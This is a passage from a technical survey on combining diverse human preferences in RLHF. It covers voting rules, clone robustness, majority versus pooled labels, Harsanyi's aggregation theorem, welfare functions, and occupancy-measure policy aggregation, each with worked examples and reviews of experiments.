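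Xiao and colleagues tried to explain why RLHF works well in practice when the Borda count lacks nearly all the majority properties that theorists want. They argue that developers usually collect only one label per pair. Each recorded share is then 1 or 0, as it would be after a majority vote, and the fit follows the Copeland score of the recorded labels. A response that wins all of its recorded comparisons receives the highest reward.

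The theorem guarantees only that the reward model is consistent with the labels, and the winner among the labels may not be the winner in the population. In the example of the three communities, B is the Condorcet winner, but if one randomly chosen person labels each pair, B wins both of its comparisons only 28% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons 24% of the time and C 23%, and in the remaining 25% of cases the labels form a cycle. With a single labeller per pair, the labels therefore hardly reflect what the population prefers. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts probably averages out some of this randomness, but then it is in effect learning from pooled percentages, so the Borda result applies again.

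Unanimity also fails with one labeller per pair. If the labels put A above B, B above C and C above A, all three responses get the same reward, although every recorded comparison of A with B favours A. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the consistency of ordinary RLHF "largely incidental", a by-product of tight budgets. They recommend majority labels for developers who can afford several labellers per pair.

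### The problem of near-duplicate responses

The Borda count lacks independence of clones. It scores each answer by how often people prefer it to a random rival, so the number of versions of an answer in the pool affects the result.

In the three-community example, B leads with a Borda score of 0.53 against 0.49 for A. Suppose the pool instead contains five wordings of C, the plain-language answer, and everyone regards them as equivalent. A beats C by slightly more than B does, so the extra copies help A more. A now wins by 0.522 to 0.518, although nobody's preferences have changed.

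Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, set out what a fit should do instead. When a near-duplicate joins the pool, it should receive almost the same reward as the original, and the other rewards should hardly move. They proved that the standard fit doesn't meet this requirement and proposed a weighted loss that does:

sum over pairs of w(y) × w(z) × (loss for the pair) + (λ/2) × sum over y of w(y) × r(y)²

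The second term penalizes large rewards, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights are defined by treating every possible response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. The weight w(y) is the share of that space closer to y than to any other candidate, so five wordings of one answer split a single region. If A, B and C have regions of equal size, each wording of C gets a weight of 1/15 while A and B keep 1/3 each, and B ranks first again.

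The guarantee holds if people's preferences change smoothly across the space, so it depends on how the developer measures similarity. A measure based mainly on wording might put "take this with food" next to "do not take this with food", although patients would view the two very differently. The measure can also create the distortion it is supposed to remove. If C's region were five times as large as A's or B's, A would win again even with no duplicates in the pool. Halpern and colleagues observe that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close.

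Majority labels partly protect against duplicate responses. Extra copies of a losing response can't displace a Condorcet winner, because the winner beats each copy too. This protection fails when majority preferences form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win. Adding two rewordings of B gives A three wins, while C still has one.

### Experiments on keeping or removing disagreement

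Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test these choices most directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. The raters disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to train seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling the disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

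| Treatment of disagreement | Labels per rated response | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About 3 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 1, for the few responses without disagreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information that developers shouldn't discard as noise.

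But the conditions also differed in the amount of data. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, whereas majority vote left one label per response, about a third as many. Requiring unanimity probably left only about 260 responses, which could explain most of its poor result. The most informative comparison is with averaging, which also leaves one label per response but did nearly as well as keeping every rating. So the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, and neither can the preservation of individual disagreement, since averaging removes that too. Averaging does retain the degree of toxicity that people perceived. Majority vote may have done little better than keeping one person's rating because the researchers broke ties at random, and with about three raters and a five-point scale there must have been many.

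The results are therefore stronger evidence against majority labels than against combining preferences in the data. Lower toxicity is also not the same as fair representation. The men in the study rated responses as less toxic than the women did, and models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. A developer who cared only about the toxicity score would have a reason to leave the men out, even though excluding them would be unrepresentative. To test representation, researchers would have to check how well the trained model's behaviour matches each group's own judgments.

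*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where majority labels cause problems in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three people as hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all the annotators saw some harm but disagreed on whether it amounted to hate. The disagreement doesn't seem to come from carelessness, because annotators who chose different labels had usually highlighted many of the same words as their reason.

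A classifier trained on majority labels was right about 80% of the time on posts that annotators agreed on and 58% on disputed ones. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because when annotators split two to one, a randomly chosen annotator matches the majority only two times in three. A more worrying result is that the classifier's average confidence was 0.71 when it confused hateful and offensive posts, compared with 0.65 for a classifier trained on the actual split of votes. But training on the split didn't make the classifier significantly more accurate. The experiment used small classifiers, and a reward model for a chatbot might behave differently.

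### Whether pooling has to hide who disagreed

The main objection to combining preferences in the data is that nobody can undo it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who needed the grant, and nothing in the pooled data identifies those students.

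Defenders can reply that a developer can train on a single pooled dataset and still record who made each comparison, or at least some relevant facts about them. The developer can then use these records to correct an unrepresentative sample. If low-income students are 20% of the people the chatbot affects but only 5% of the annotators, the developer can give their comparisons four times the weight. Even an identifier that only links one person's answers is useful. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between strong and opposite views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under mild conditions.

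Developers who lack these records can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response, and a wide range suggests hidden context. They tested this method on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, without telling the model which was which, and it detected the conflict. When they marked down responses with a wide range, the reward model was much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, and a conflict between communities could be harder to detect.

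Keeping identities solves only part of the problem. Reweighting can correct for a group that is missing from the sample, but low-income students at their proper 20% would still lose to the other 80%. Recording identities also does little good if the developer later merges the annotators' judgments carelessly. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a version of their classifier with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, then averaged the outputs to reach a verdict. It was less overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.50 on its mistakes in separating hateful from offensive posts. But its accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55%, and it was right only about a quarter of the time on those labelled offensive. The researchers point out that averaging merges the annotators again and can erase minority views that the separate outputs had learned. They suggest weighting groups of annotators deliberately,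 but they couldn't test this because HateXplain doesn't record who its annotators were.

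## The case for combining reward functions

A developer who knows who made each comparison can reweight a pooled dataset, but can also learn a separate reward function for each person or community and combine these functions with a formula of their choice. This formula, which economists call a welfare function, takes the rewards that different people get from a response and returns one number for the group.

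The main attraction of combining reward functions is that people can read the formula that combines them and argue about it. A newspaper could explain "maximise the average" or "do the best for whoever is worst off". The developer can also change the formula later without collecting new data, because they still have the separate reward functions.

Separate reward functions also preserve strong preferences that pooling understates. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) takes the population's average reward as the goal and shows that a pooled fit can miss it badly. In a case like the paper's, 70% of people gain 1 point from a new response and 30% lose 10. The average effect is a loss of 2.3 points, but about 51% of comparisons favour the new response, so the pooled fit ranks it higher. The paper justifies averaging with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in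 1955.

### What Harsanyi proved

The theorem concerns prospects, which are gambles over possible outcomes. It has three premises:

1. Each person evaluates prospects by expected utility. Every outcome has a number for that person, and they prefer the prospect with the higher average number, weighted by probability.
2. The group's evaluation of prospects has the same form.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for the group. If it is also better for someone, it is better for the group.

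The conclusion is that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an informal proof that works roughly as follows. Suppose that Ann wants one feature in a chatbot, Bob wants another, and neither cares about the other's feature. One gamble gives an even chance of both features or neither. A second gives an even chance of Ann's feature alone or Bob's alone. Ann has a 50% chance of getting her feature either way, so she is indifferent, and so is Bob. By the third premise, the group is indifferent too. The second premise turns this into an equation:

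½ U(both) + ½ U(neither) = ½ U(Ann's alone) + ½ U(Bob's alone)

If U(neither) is 0, then U(both) = U(Ann's alone) + U(Bob's alone). When only Ann is affected, the group's ranking must follow hers, so U(Ann's alone) is her own utility times some weight. The same is true of Bob, so U(both) is a weighted sum of their utilities.

This setting suits language models unusually well because a policy is a gamble over responses. The result also holds approximately if a rule satisfies the third premise only approximately. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the violations are no larger than some bound, the group's utility stays within half that bound of a weighted sum.

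However, the theorem does not determine the weights. The unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so a developer could double Ann's numbers, halve her weight and get the same group ranking. To justify equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. That principle makes sense only if we can compare different people's well-being.

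The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's sum may not be a sum of well-being, a dispute that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) revisit. The utilities come from choices between gambles, and a cautious person's utility may rise less with each extra unit of well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, five units each for Ann and Bob gives a higher sum than ten for Ann and none for Bob, although total well-being is the same. The sum then gives priority to people who are worse off, which classical utilitarianism does not do.

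Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't guarantee that learned rewards match the gambles people would accept. A Bradley–Terry reward reflects how consistently someone picks one response over another. Whether such comparisons can reveal the average reward is a separate problem. The theorem gives developers a good reason to add up the right numbers if they have them, but it doesn't show that reward models supply those numbers.

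### Sum, minimum and product

The utilitarian rule maximises the sum or average of people's rewards. The maximin rule maximises the lowest reward. Nash welfare, named after the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of people's gains over a baseline, which is 0 in this example:

| Response | Ann's reward | Bob's reward | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | **10** | 1 | 9 |
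| Y | 6 | 3 | 9 | 3 | **18** |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | **4** | 16 |

Each rule picks a different response. Multiplying all of Bob's rewards by ten leaves his preferences unchanged, but it makes the sum and the maximin rule swap choices, so that the sum favours Z and the maximin rule favours X. The product still favours Y, although it would change if the developer moved Bob's baseline.

Maximin violates one of Harsanyi's premises, and which one depends on when the developer takes the minimum. Suppose that response P gives Ann 8 and Bob 0, Q gives Ann 0 and Bob 8, and R gives each of them 3. If the developer takes the minimum for each response, R scores 3 and the others 0, so the system always writes R. But Ann and Bob would both prefer a coin flip between P and Q, which gives each of them 4 on average, so this version violates the third premise. If the developer instead averages each person's reward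 over the whole policy and then takes the minimum, the coin flip scores highest. This violates the second premise, because the group now values the coin flip more than either of its possible outcomes. Many people would accept that, since a coin flip seems fairer than giving Ann what she wants. A weighted sum gives the same result whether the developer combines the rewards before or after averaging.

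In the three-community example, taking the minimum for each response means always answering B. Applying maximin to the whole policy, without a KL penalty, gives A and B probabilities of 4/9 each and C a probability of 1/9. This policy is worth 1.33 to every community. Community 2 can barely understand A or B, but it gets C, the plain-language answer, only one time in nine because its members value C so highly that a little of it brings them level with everyone else. Community size has no effect on this result, so a community with 1% of the population would count as much as one with 40%.

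### Learning a reward function for each person

Few annotators make enough comparisons to train a whole reward model. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, address this by assuming that people judge responses by the same underlying features but give them different weights:

reward of response y for person i = θ_i · ψ(y)

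Here ψ(y) is a short list of features that the developer learns from everyone's data, and θ_i is person i's list of weights. Suppose a language model represents each response with 4,096 numbers and there are 1,000 annotators. Separate linear reward models would need about 4.1 million parameters. If ten shared features are enough, the total falls to about 51,000, and adding a new person takes ten more. The statistical guarantee requires the annotators to be diverse, because the developer can't learn a feature well if hardly anyone's judgments depend on it.

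Park and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using 5,373 comparisons from each of the five most prolific annotators. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the personal reward models predicted the annotators' choices significantly better than a single shared one. A version that sorted the annotators into two clusters also did significantly better than the shared model. However, a typical user would provide far less data than these annotators did.

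### A family of welfare functions

To combine the reward functions, Park and colleagues propose a family of rules with one adjustable number, α:

combined reward = (1/α) × log(average of exp(α × r_i))

At α = 0, the rule is defined as the plain average. As α falls, low rewards count for more and the rule approaches the minimum, while as α rises, it approaches the maximum. In the table above, the rule selects X at α = 0, Y at α = −0.2 and Z at α = −1.

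Park and colleagues derive the family from six axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: if one person gains and nobody loses, the result is better.
- *Symmetry*: it doesn't matter who gets which reward.
- *Continuity*: small changes in rewards don't cause jumps in the collective ranking.
- *Independence of unconcerned agents*: people who get the same reward from both options don't affect the choice between them.
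- *Translation independence*: adding the same constant to everyone's rewards changes nothing.
- *The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*: moving reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement.

The last axiom rules out more of the family than Park and colleagues acknowledge. At α = 1, rewards of 0 and 2 score 1.43, while rewards of 1 and 1 score only 1, so the unequal pair ranks higher. The plain average scores both pairs the same, which also fails because the axiom requires the equal pair to score higher. The pure minimum fails monotonicity because it doesn't change when someone who isn't worst off gains. Only finite negative values of α satisfy all six axioms. A developer who accepts them must therefore reject the weighted sum that Harsanyi's premises imply, and the disagreement is about whether equality matters in itself.

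### When pooling opinions gives the same result

Park and colleagues also consider a richer kind of preference data, in which each person divides 100% among the candidate responses instead of picking one. The developer pools these *probabilistic opinions* before training:

pooled share of a response = (sum of P_i^α)^(1/α), rescaled so that the shares add up to one

P_i is the share that person i gives the response. With α = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with α = 0 it is defined as the geometric mean.

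The equivalence theorem relates this data-stage method to the family of welfare functions. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to several options. In this model, each person's share for a response is P_i = exp(r_i)/Z_i, where Z_i is the sum of exp(r_i) over all the candidates, so exp(α × r_i) equals Z_i^α × P_i^α. If Z_i is the same for everyone, it cancels when the developer rescales, and pooling opinions gives the same probabilities as combining rewards with the same α.

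Park and colleagues assume only that everyone's rewards share a lower bound, which isn't enough to ensure that combining rewards and pooling opinions give the same result. In the three-community example, every community's lowest reward is 0, but Z is about 11 for communities 1 and 3 and about 2,985 for community 2. With α = 1, combining the rewards gives C a probability of 99%, while pooling the opinions gives it 41%. Both methods give 41% if the developer first subtracts about 5.6 from all of community 2's rewards. The developer can't learn from comparisons whether to do that, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. At α = 0, subtracting a constant from a community's rewards makes no difference.

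The theorem shows that preferences can be combined early without losing information about their strength. Whether that information is lost depends on what each person reports. With one anonymous choice per comparison, the developer can observe only the arithmetic mean of people's choice probabilities, which corresponds to α = 1 and is 49% for C against B. Averaging the rewards corresponds to the geometric mean, which is 82% for the same comparison. To calculate it, the developer needs each community's probabilities separately.

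This requires very accurate reports. Someone who prefers one response to another with 99% probability has a reward gap of 4.6, and at 99.9% the gap is 6.9. Few people could reliably tell whether their own preference is 99% or 99.9%. Some might also exaggerate on purpose, so Park and colleagues also design payments that reward honesty.

### How a single reward model treats a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single reward model can't represent a diverse population. They proved a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those that would suit a particular group:

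distance ≥ ε × (1 − η) / (4D)

η is the group's share of the data and D limits the size of the features that describe a response. With two groups, ε is how far apart their choice probabilities are. The bound grows as a group becomes smaller or its preferences more unusual. From this they derive a minimum loss for the group, compared with a model trained for that group alone.

Almost any shared model would fail the standard behind what Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, because no single policy can be the best for two groups that want different things. The policy their own method produces fails it too. The theorem is better read as describing who loses out when a developer pools the data. In their experiments, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. With equal numbers of each, the pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices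 70% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

Their alternative first sorts annotators into groups. The developer starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. In the simulations, four rounds put every annotator in the right group. The developer then trains the policy, at each step finding the group with the lowest average reward and improving the policy for that group. This is the version of maximin that applies to the whole policy.

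In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were positive and short. This is an easy case because the two aims are compatible.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained Tulu 2, a model with seven billion parameters, for three pairs of groups, and used GPT-4 to judge how often its answers beat the original model's. For one pair, the maximin model's answers won 60% of the time by the second group's preferences, against 45% for a model trained with a single reward model on ten-to-one data. But the maximin model's reward functions came from evenly split annotators, so a single reward model trained on even data is a fairer comparison. In that comparison, the second group's advantage shrinks to between 2 and 8 points across the three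 pairs, which could easily be chance with only 50 test prompts.

### Tests with countries and demographic groups

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025) compared four ways of combining group rewards. In its federated design, each group kept its raw data and sent only reward scores to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which supplied 2,554 multiple-choice questions. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, predicted either the distribution of a typical group's answers or their order of popularity. Each country's reward score measured how well the prediction matched that country's answers, as estimated by a separate model.

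The server combined the scores by taking their average, minimum or maximum, or by an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served poorly so far. Srewa and colleagues measured fairness with an index:

fairness = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

The index is calculated from the countries' scores on each question and then averaged over questions. It is 1 when every country gets the same score, even if that score is very poor.

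On the prediction task, fairness was 0.98 or 0.99 under every rule when they trained on and measured the distance between distributions, so the choice hardly mattered. On the ranking task, training on a Borda-style score produced larger differences:

| Rule | Fairness | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
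| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Srewa and colleagues say the adaptive rule did best for the worst-served country, with a score of 0.61, but their table lists that figure as the average score. The plain average did slightly better than the adaptive rule for the worst-served country. The maximum rule was no worse than the adaptive rule for the countries doing badly, although it might be expected to leave them worse off. The countries' answers may not conflict enough to test the rules properly, a possibility that Srewa and colleagues also raise.

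The same team's follow-up, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, came out in April 2026 and has more convincing results. They dropped the maximum rule, revised the adaptive one, and added two more small models and a survey of American demographic groups. These are the ranking results for the countries:

| Model | Rule | Fairness | Average score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
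| Gemma-2-2B | Average | 0.854 | 0.469 | 0.359 |
| | Minimum | 0.873 | 0.475 | 0.420 |
| | Adaptive | 0.891 | 0.511 | 0.461 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Average | 0.853 | 0.526 | 0.417 |
| | Minimum | 0.845 | 0.451 | 0.431 |
| | Adaptive | 0.882 | 0.536 | 0.487 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Average | 0.782 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| | Minimum | 0.821 | 0.422 | 0.409 |
| | Adaptive | 0.821 | 0.442 | 0.429 |

The largest improvement over plain averaging for the worst-served country was 28%, on Gemma. Plain averaging left that country at 0.359, below the 0.434 the model had scored before this training. The results were closer on the American survey, where the minimum rule did slightly better than the adaptive rule for the worst-served group on two of the three models.

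The minimum rule doesn't always do best for the worst-served group. This is probably in part because it takes the lowest score on each question, which may come from a different country each time, whereas the tables report each country's average over all questions. The adaptive rule tracks those averages. With many groups its exponents are small, so it behaves much like a weighted average whose weights shift towards groups that are falling behind.

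These experiments show that the choice of welfare function can make a real difference, but they don't settle which one to use for a chatbot, because the models only had to guess survey answers. People who disagree about immigration might still agree on how a chatbot should discuss it.

### Whose scale?

Critics of adding rewards point out that the result depends on the scale of each person's rewards. Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1, which looks neutral, gives someone who barely cares about the answer as much influence as someone whose health depends on it.

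Rescaling also makes the result depend on which responses are on the list. In the three-community example, A wins after rescaling. Suppose the list also included D, an insulting response that nobody wants, with a reward of −8 for community 1 and 0 for the others. This would widen community 1's range so much that its rescaled rewards for A, B and C would be almost the same, at 1, 0.9 and 0.8. The averages would become 0.525 for A, 0.654 for B and 0.670 for C, so C would win instead of A.

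Defenders can reply that refusing to compare people's utilities doesn't avoid the problem. Harsanyi argued that anyone whose choices satisfy his premises acts as if they were making such comparisons, whether or not the comparisons have a factual basis. On this view, a developer who satisfies the premises has already set the weights and should publish them. This reply works only against critics who accept the premises. A developer can instead reject one of them and use a rule that ignores the scale of people's utilities, as some methods for combining policies do.

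### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to the aim of satisfying people's combined preferences. They argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, and that reducing those preferences to a single number loses the reasons. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that a person has no rate at which they would trade one for the other. They also argue that rational people don't have to maximise expected utility, which, if true, would undermine Harsanyi's first two premises.

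Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that alignment methods do not separate judgments about whether an answer meets a standard from overall preferences. An annotator who marks one answer as more accurate may not prefer it overall. They would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and have everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. Different systems could then follow different standards, and nobody would need to compute what humanity as a whole prefers.

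Part of this objection has a technical answer. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon) extends the theorem to people who can't rank every pair of options. Each person then has a set of utility functions, and the group's preferences follow from a set of weighted sums instead of one. This accommodates incommensurable values, but it may leave the group without a ranking of some responses that a chatbot has to choose between.

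Agreed standards raise a similar difficulty. People who agree that an assistant should be honest and kind may still disagree about what it should tell a frightened patient, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each standard and whose interpretation to use. Reward functions can help with this because they can represent standards as well as preferences. Park and colleagues, for example, combined separate rewards for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of a summary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could accept the same mathematics if the rewards represented agreed standards, but the weights would then be justified by the negotiation rather than by Harsanyi's theorem.

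## The case for combining policies through occupancy measures

A developer who won't add up people's rewards because the units are arbitrary needs a rule that doesn't depend on units. Alamdari and colleagues look for one at the policy stage. A person's behaviour doesn't reveal the units of their rewards, but changing those units doesn't change how the person ranks policies. A rule that uses only these rankings is therefore automatically scale-invariant.

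A ranking of policies holds more information than a ranking of responses, because policies can mix responses. In the three-community example, community 2 gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 8, so its members are indifferent between a policy that always gives B and one that gives C one time in eight and A otherwise. A full ranking of policies records that trade-off, and omits only how much community 2 cares compared with the other communities.

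However, a person's best behaviour doesn't reveal their full ranking. Someone who always picks A might have B or C as their second choice. The developer needs more data, such as comparisons between inferior options. Alamdari and colleagues assume that the reward functions are accurate up to scale.

### Describing a policy by what it does

An occupancy measure, written d(s, a), records how often a policy reaches situation s and takes action a there. For a task that ends, this can be the expected number of times per run. For a task that continues indefinitely, it is a share of the time. A person's expected return, meaning the total or average reward they can expect, is then

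return = sum over all pairs (s, a) of d(s, a) × R(s, a)

where R is their reward function. This is linear in d, so a half-and-half mixture of two occupancy measures earns exactly the average of their returns. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) points out that returns are generally not linear in the action probabilities themselves.

Not every list of frequencies is possible, because a policy must enter a situation as often as it leaves it. These balance conditions and the requirement that frequencies can't be negative define a flat-sided shape called a polytope. A task with 243 situations and six actions has about 10^189 policies that never randomise. But *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) explains that one balance equation per situation is enough to describe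 the polytope that contains them and all their mixtures. The developer can turn any point in it back into a policy by dividing each d(s, a) by the total for situation s.

### Why averaging situation by situation fails

Suppose a robot carries a parcel down the left or right corridor, then either puts it down gently or drops it. Ann and Bob both give a gentle delivery a reward of 1 and a dropped parcel 0, and neither cares about the route. Ann's policy goes left and puts the parcel down gently. It would drop the parcel on the right, but this doesn't lower its reward because it never goes there. Bob's policy goes right and puts the parcel down gently, but would drop it on the left.

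| | Ann's policy | Bob's policy | Average of action probabilities | Average of occupancy measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of going left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a gentle delivery if on the left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of a gentle delivery if on the right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected return for both people | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Averaging the action probabilities gives Bob's policy half the weight in the left corridor, where it has no useful behaviour. The robot then drops half the parcels. Both people prefer either original policy to this one, so the method violates unanimity. In the average occupancy measure, half the deliveries are gentle ones on the left, half are gentle ones on the right, and no parcels are dropped. Converting it back gives a policy that is always gentle.

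Tossing a coin once to choose one person's policy, then following it for the whole run, has the same effect. *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) proves a converse, that any policy that randomises in each situation has the same occupancy measure as randomly picking one non-randomising policy at the start and following it throughout. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the conversion shifts the weights exactly as an arithmetic mean of token probabilities requires.

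Averaging occupancy measures can still violate unanimity when people want different things. Suppose Ann gives X, Y and Z rewards of 1, 0 and 0.9, and Bob gives them 0, 1 and 0.9. Averaging their best policies gives a policy that splits its time equally between X and Y and earns each of them 0.5, but always choosing Z would earn each of them 0.9. Averaging misses this compromise because it uses only each person's best policy. A rule has to search the whole polytope of occupancy measures to find it.

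### Volume in place of rank

Most voting rules use an option's position in each voter's ranking. A polytope contains infinitely many policies, so Alamdari and colleagues replace position with volume. If Ann likes a policy at least as much as those in 70% of the polytope's volume, its quantile for her is 0.7.

With one prompt and three responses, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies of always answering A, B or C. These are the quantiles of some policies in the three-community example, treating each community's members as identical:

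| Policy | A | B | C | Quantile, community 1 | Quantile, community 2 | Quantile, community 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Trained on the average reward | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Maximum quantile fairness | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Volumetric Borda count | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

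### The proportional veto core

The proportional veto core gives every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 35% of the population can block a policy if its members all prefer more than 65% of the polytope to it. The core consists of the policies that no group can block. According to *k-Approval Veto* (2025), Moulin introduced the idea by extending Mueller's veto procedure from individuals to coalitions, and later researchers applied it to siting wind farms and disposing of nuclear fuel.

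To find a policy in the core, the developer has n people take turns removing the part of the remaining polytope that they like least. Each person removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, so some policies are left at the end. No coalition can block a surviving policy, because everything that a member removed was worse for that member than the survivor. The set of policies that the whole coalition prefers to the survivor therefore excludes everything its members removed, which makes the set too small for a veto. (The full definition allows a small margin of error, which ensures that the core isn't empty.) The order in which people take turns can affect which policies survive.

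In the three-community example, always answering B is the Condorcet winner, but it is outside the core because community 2, with 35% of the population, prefers 87.5% of policies to it. Always answering A and always answering C are also outside the core. The policy trained on the average reward is outside it too, because community 1, with 40% of the population, prefers about 92% of policies to that one.

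People can use this kind of veto even against a policy they find acceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) proposes a variant in which only people who disapprove of an option can join a coalition against it. A computer can check this version efficiently when the list of options is finite.

### Quantile fairness

A policy is q-quantile fair if its quantile is at least q for every person. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always achieves

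q = ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ − 1)

where ℓ is the number of pairs of situation and action. This is 4/9 for three responses to a single prompt, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as ℓ grows. It doesn't depend on how many people there are or how much they disagree.

The proof uses the centroid, the polytope's centre of mass. Because return is linear, a flat cut through the centroid separates the policies that are better for a given person than the centroid policy from those that are worse. A theorem by Branko Grünbaum guarantees that each side of any such cut holds at least 1/e (about 37%) of the volume. The centroid policy is therefore better for every person than at least that fraction of the policies, measured by volume.

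The bound can't be improved, although the paper's example doesn't quite show this. In that example, each person wants a different action, and with three actions, equal probabilities give everyone a quantile of 5/9. The bound is exact if each person instead objects to a different action and is indifferent between the other two. Under any policy, some action has a probability of at least 1/3, and for the person who objects to that action, at most 4/9 of the policies in the triangle are no better than that policy.

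The centroid ignores what people want, so the developer searches for the largest possible q:

1. Choose a trial value of q.
2. For each person, find the return that exceeds a fraction q of the polytope, using repeated volume estimates.
3. Use a linear program to check whether one policy can give everyone at least that return.
4. Raise q if it can and lower it if it can't, then repeat.

Many policies may tie at the end. Alamdari and colleagues break the tie by rescaling each person's returns to run from 0 to 1 and choosing the policy with the highest total, which ensures unanimity. This tie-break sums rescaled rewards, but only to choose among policies that are already as fair as possible.

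In the three-community example, the search gives probabilities of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, and a quantile of 0.53 for every community. Multiplying community 2's rewards by 1,000 would not change this result. The policy is also in the proportional veto core, but it is only slightly better than choosing a response at random, which gives the worst-off communities a quantile of 0.50.

Community size has no effect on the result, just as with the maximin rule for rewards. A developer who wants groups to have influence in proportion to their size could instead divide decisions among them over time. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) study rules for this in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. Under these rules, a group with 20% of the voters gets at least about 20% of the decisions if its members agree in every round. They trained a model on each country's answers to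 the Moral Machine survey, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare, and used the models as the voters. When the countries' preferences differed enough, the outcomes were much more equal than those of a single model trained on everyone's answers. The rules treat decisions as independent, so they don't cover cases like the robot's, where one choice determines which situation comes next.

### Approval and Borda

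In the volumetric version of approval voting, a person approves a policy if its quantile for them reaches a threshold α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. When α is at most 1/e, a single policy can win everyone's approval, and it is easy to find once the volumes are known. When α is above 7/8, finding the winning policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

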